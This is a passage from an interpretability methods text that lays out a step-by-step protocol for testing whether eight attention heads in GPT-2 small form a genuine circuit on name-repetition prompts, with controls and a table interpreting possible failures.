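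2. Repeat the discovery method on new samples of the original prompts, breaking ties at random. Two random sets of eight heads out of 144 would share 0.44 heads on average.
3. Copy the module's activity from the same sentence with "Mary gave" in place of "John gave". The second group should shift its attention from "Mary" to "John", and the answer should change to "John".
4. Copy the activity from "When John and Mary went to the park, John gave the ball to". The repeated name and its position are the same, so nothing should change.
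5. Repeat step 3 with every component outside the two groups held at its original activation. This tests whether the arrow is direct.
6. Repeat step 3 with 1,000 random groups, matched by layer and by the size of their single effects. If the proposed module were no different from these groups, it would have the largest effect only about once in 1,000 tries.
7. Replace the activity of all 256 subsets of the eight heads with their averages over many prompts. Predict half of the results from the other half, and compare the predictions with the sum of single effects.
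8. Ablate the module on unrelated tasks, such as recalling capital cities.

Steps 6 and 7 need about 250,000 short runs, which is practical for a model of this size. The module could fail in several informative ways:

| Result | Likely meaning |
|---|---|
| Different heads on new samples | The data do not determine the group, or several groups are equally good |
| The answer changes but the second group does not | The module matters, but the arrow is wrong |
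| The second group changes only when other components are free to respond | The influence is indirect |
| Step 4 changes the answer | The heads carry more than the repeated name |
| Matched random groups have similar effects | The heads are important, but there is no evidence that they belong together |
| One head makes no difference in any subset | It is idle, or a head outside the module can replace it |
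| Unrelated tasks also suffer | The heads have a general function |
| The module fails only on new sentence patterns | The claim holds only for the original pattern |

Copying activity from other prompts may also give different results from using average values. *CircuitKIT* (2026) notes that the type of ablation can reverse the ranking of circuit discovery methods. If the module passes only with copied activity, the average values may have pushed the network into an unusual state, or backup heads may have taken over. Checking whether the remaining heads become more active would help distinguish these explanations.

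The protocol itself needs a control. In a network with a planted module, the right group should pass, and it should fail when one member is exchanged for a spare component. An untrained copy of GPT-2 small would be a further check, since no group of heads in it should pass step 3.

If the module passes every step, the researcher can say that these eight heads carry the repeated name to the second group on prompts of this kind. Another grouping could still pass, as with the XOR network. To choose between two groupings, the researcher would need an intervention for which they predict different results, such as ablating a head that belongs to the module in only one of them.
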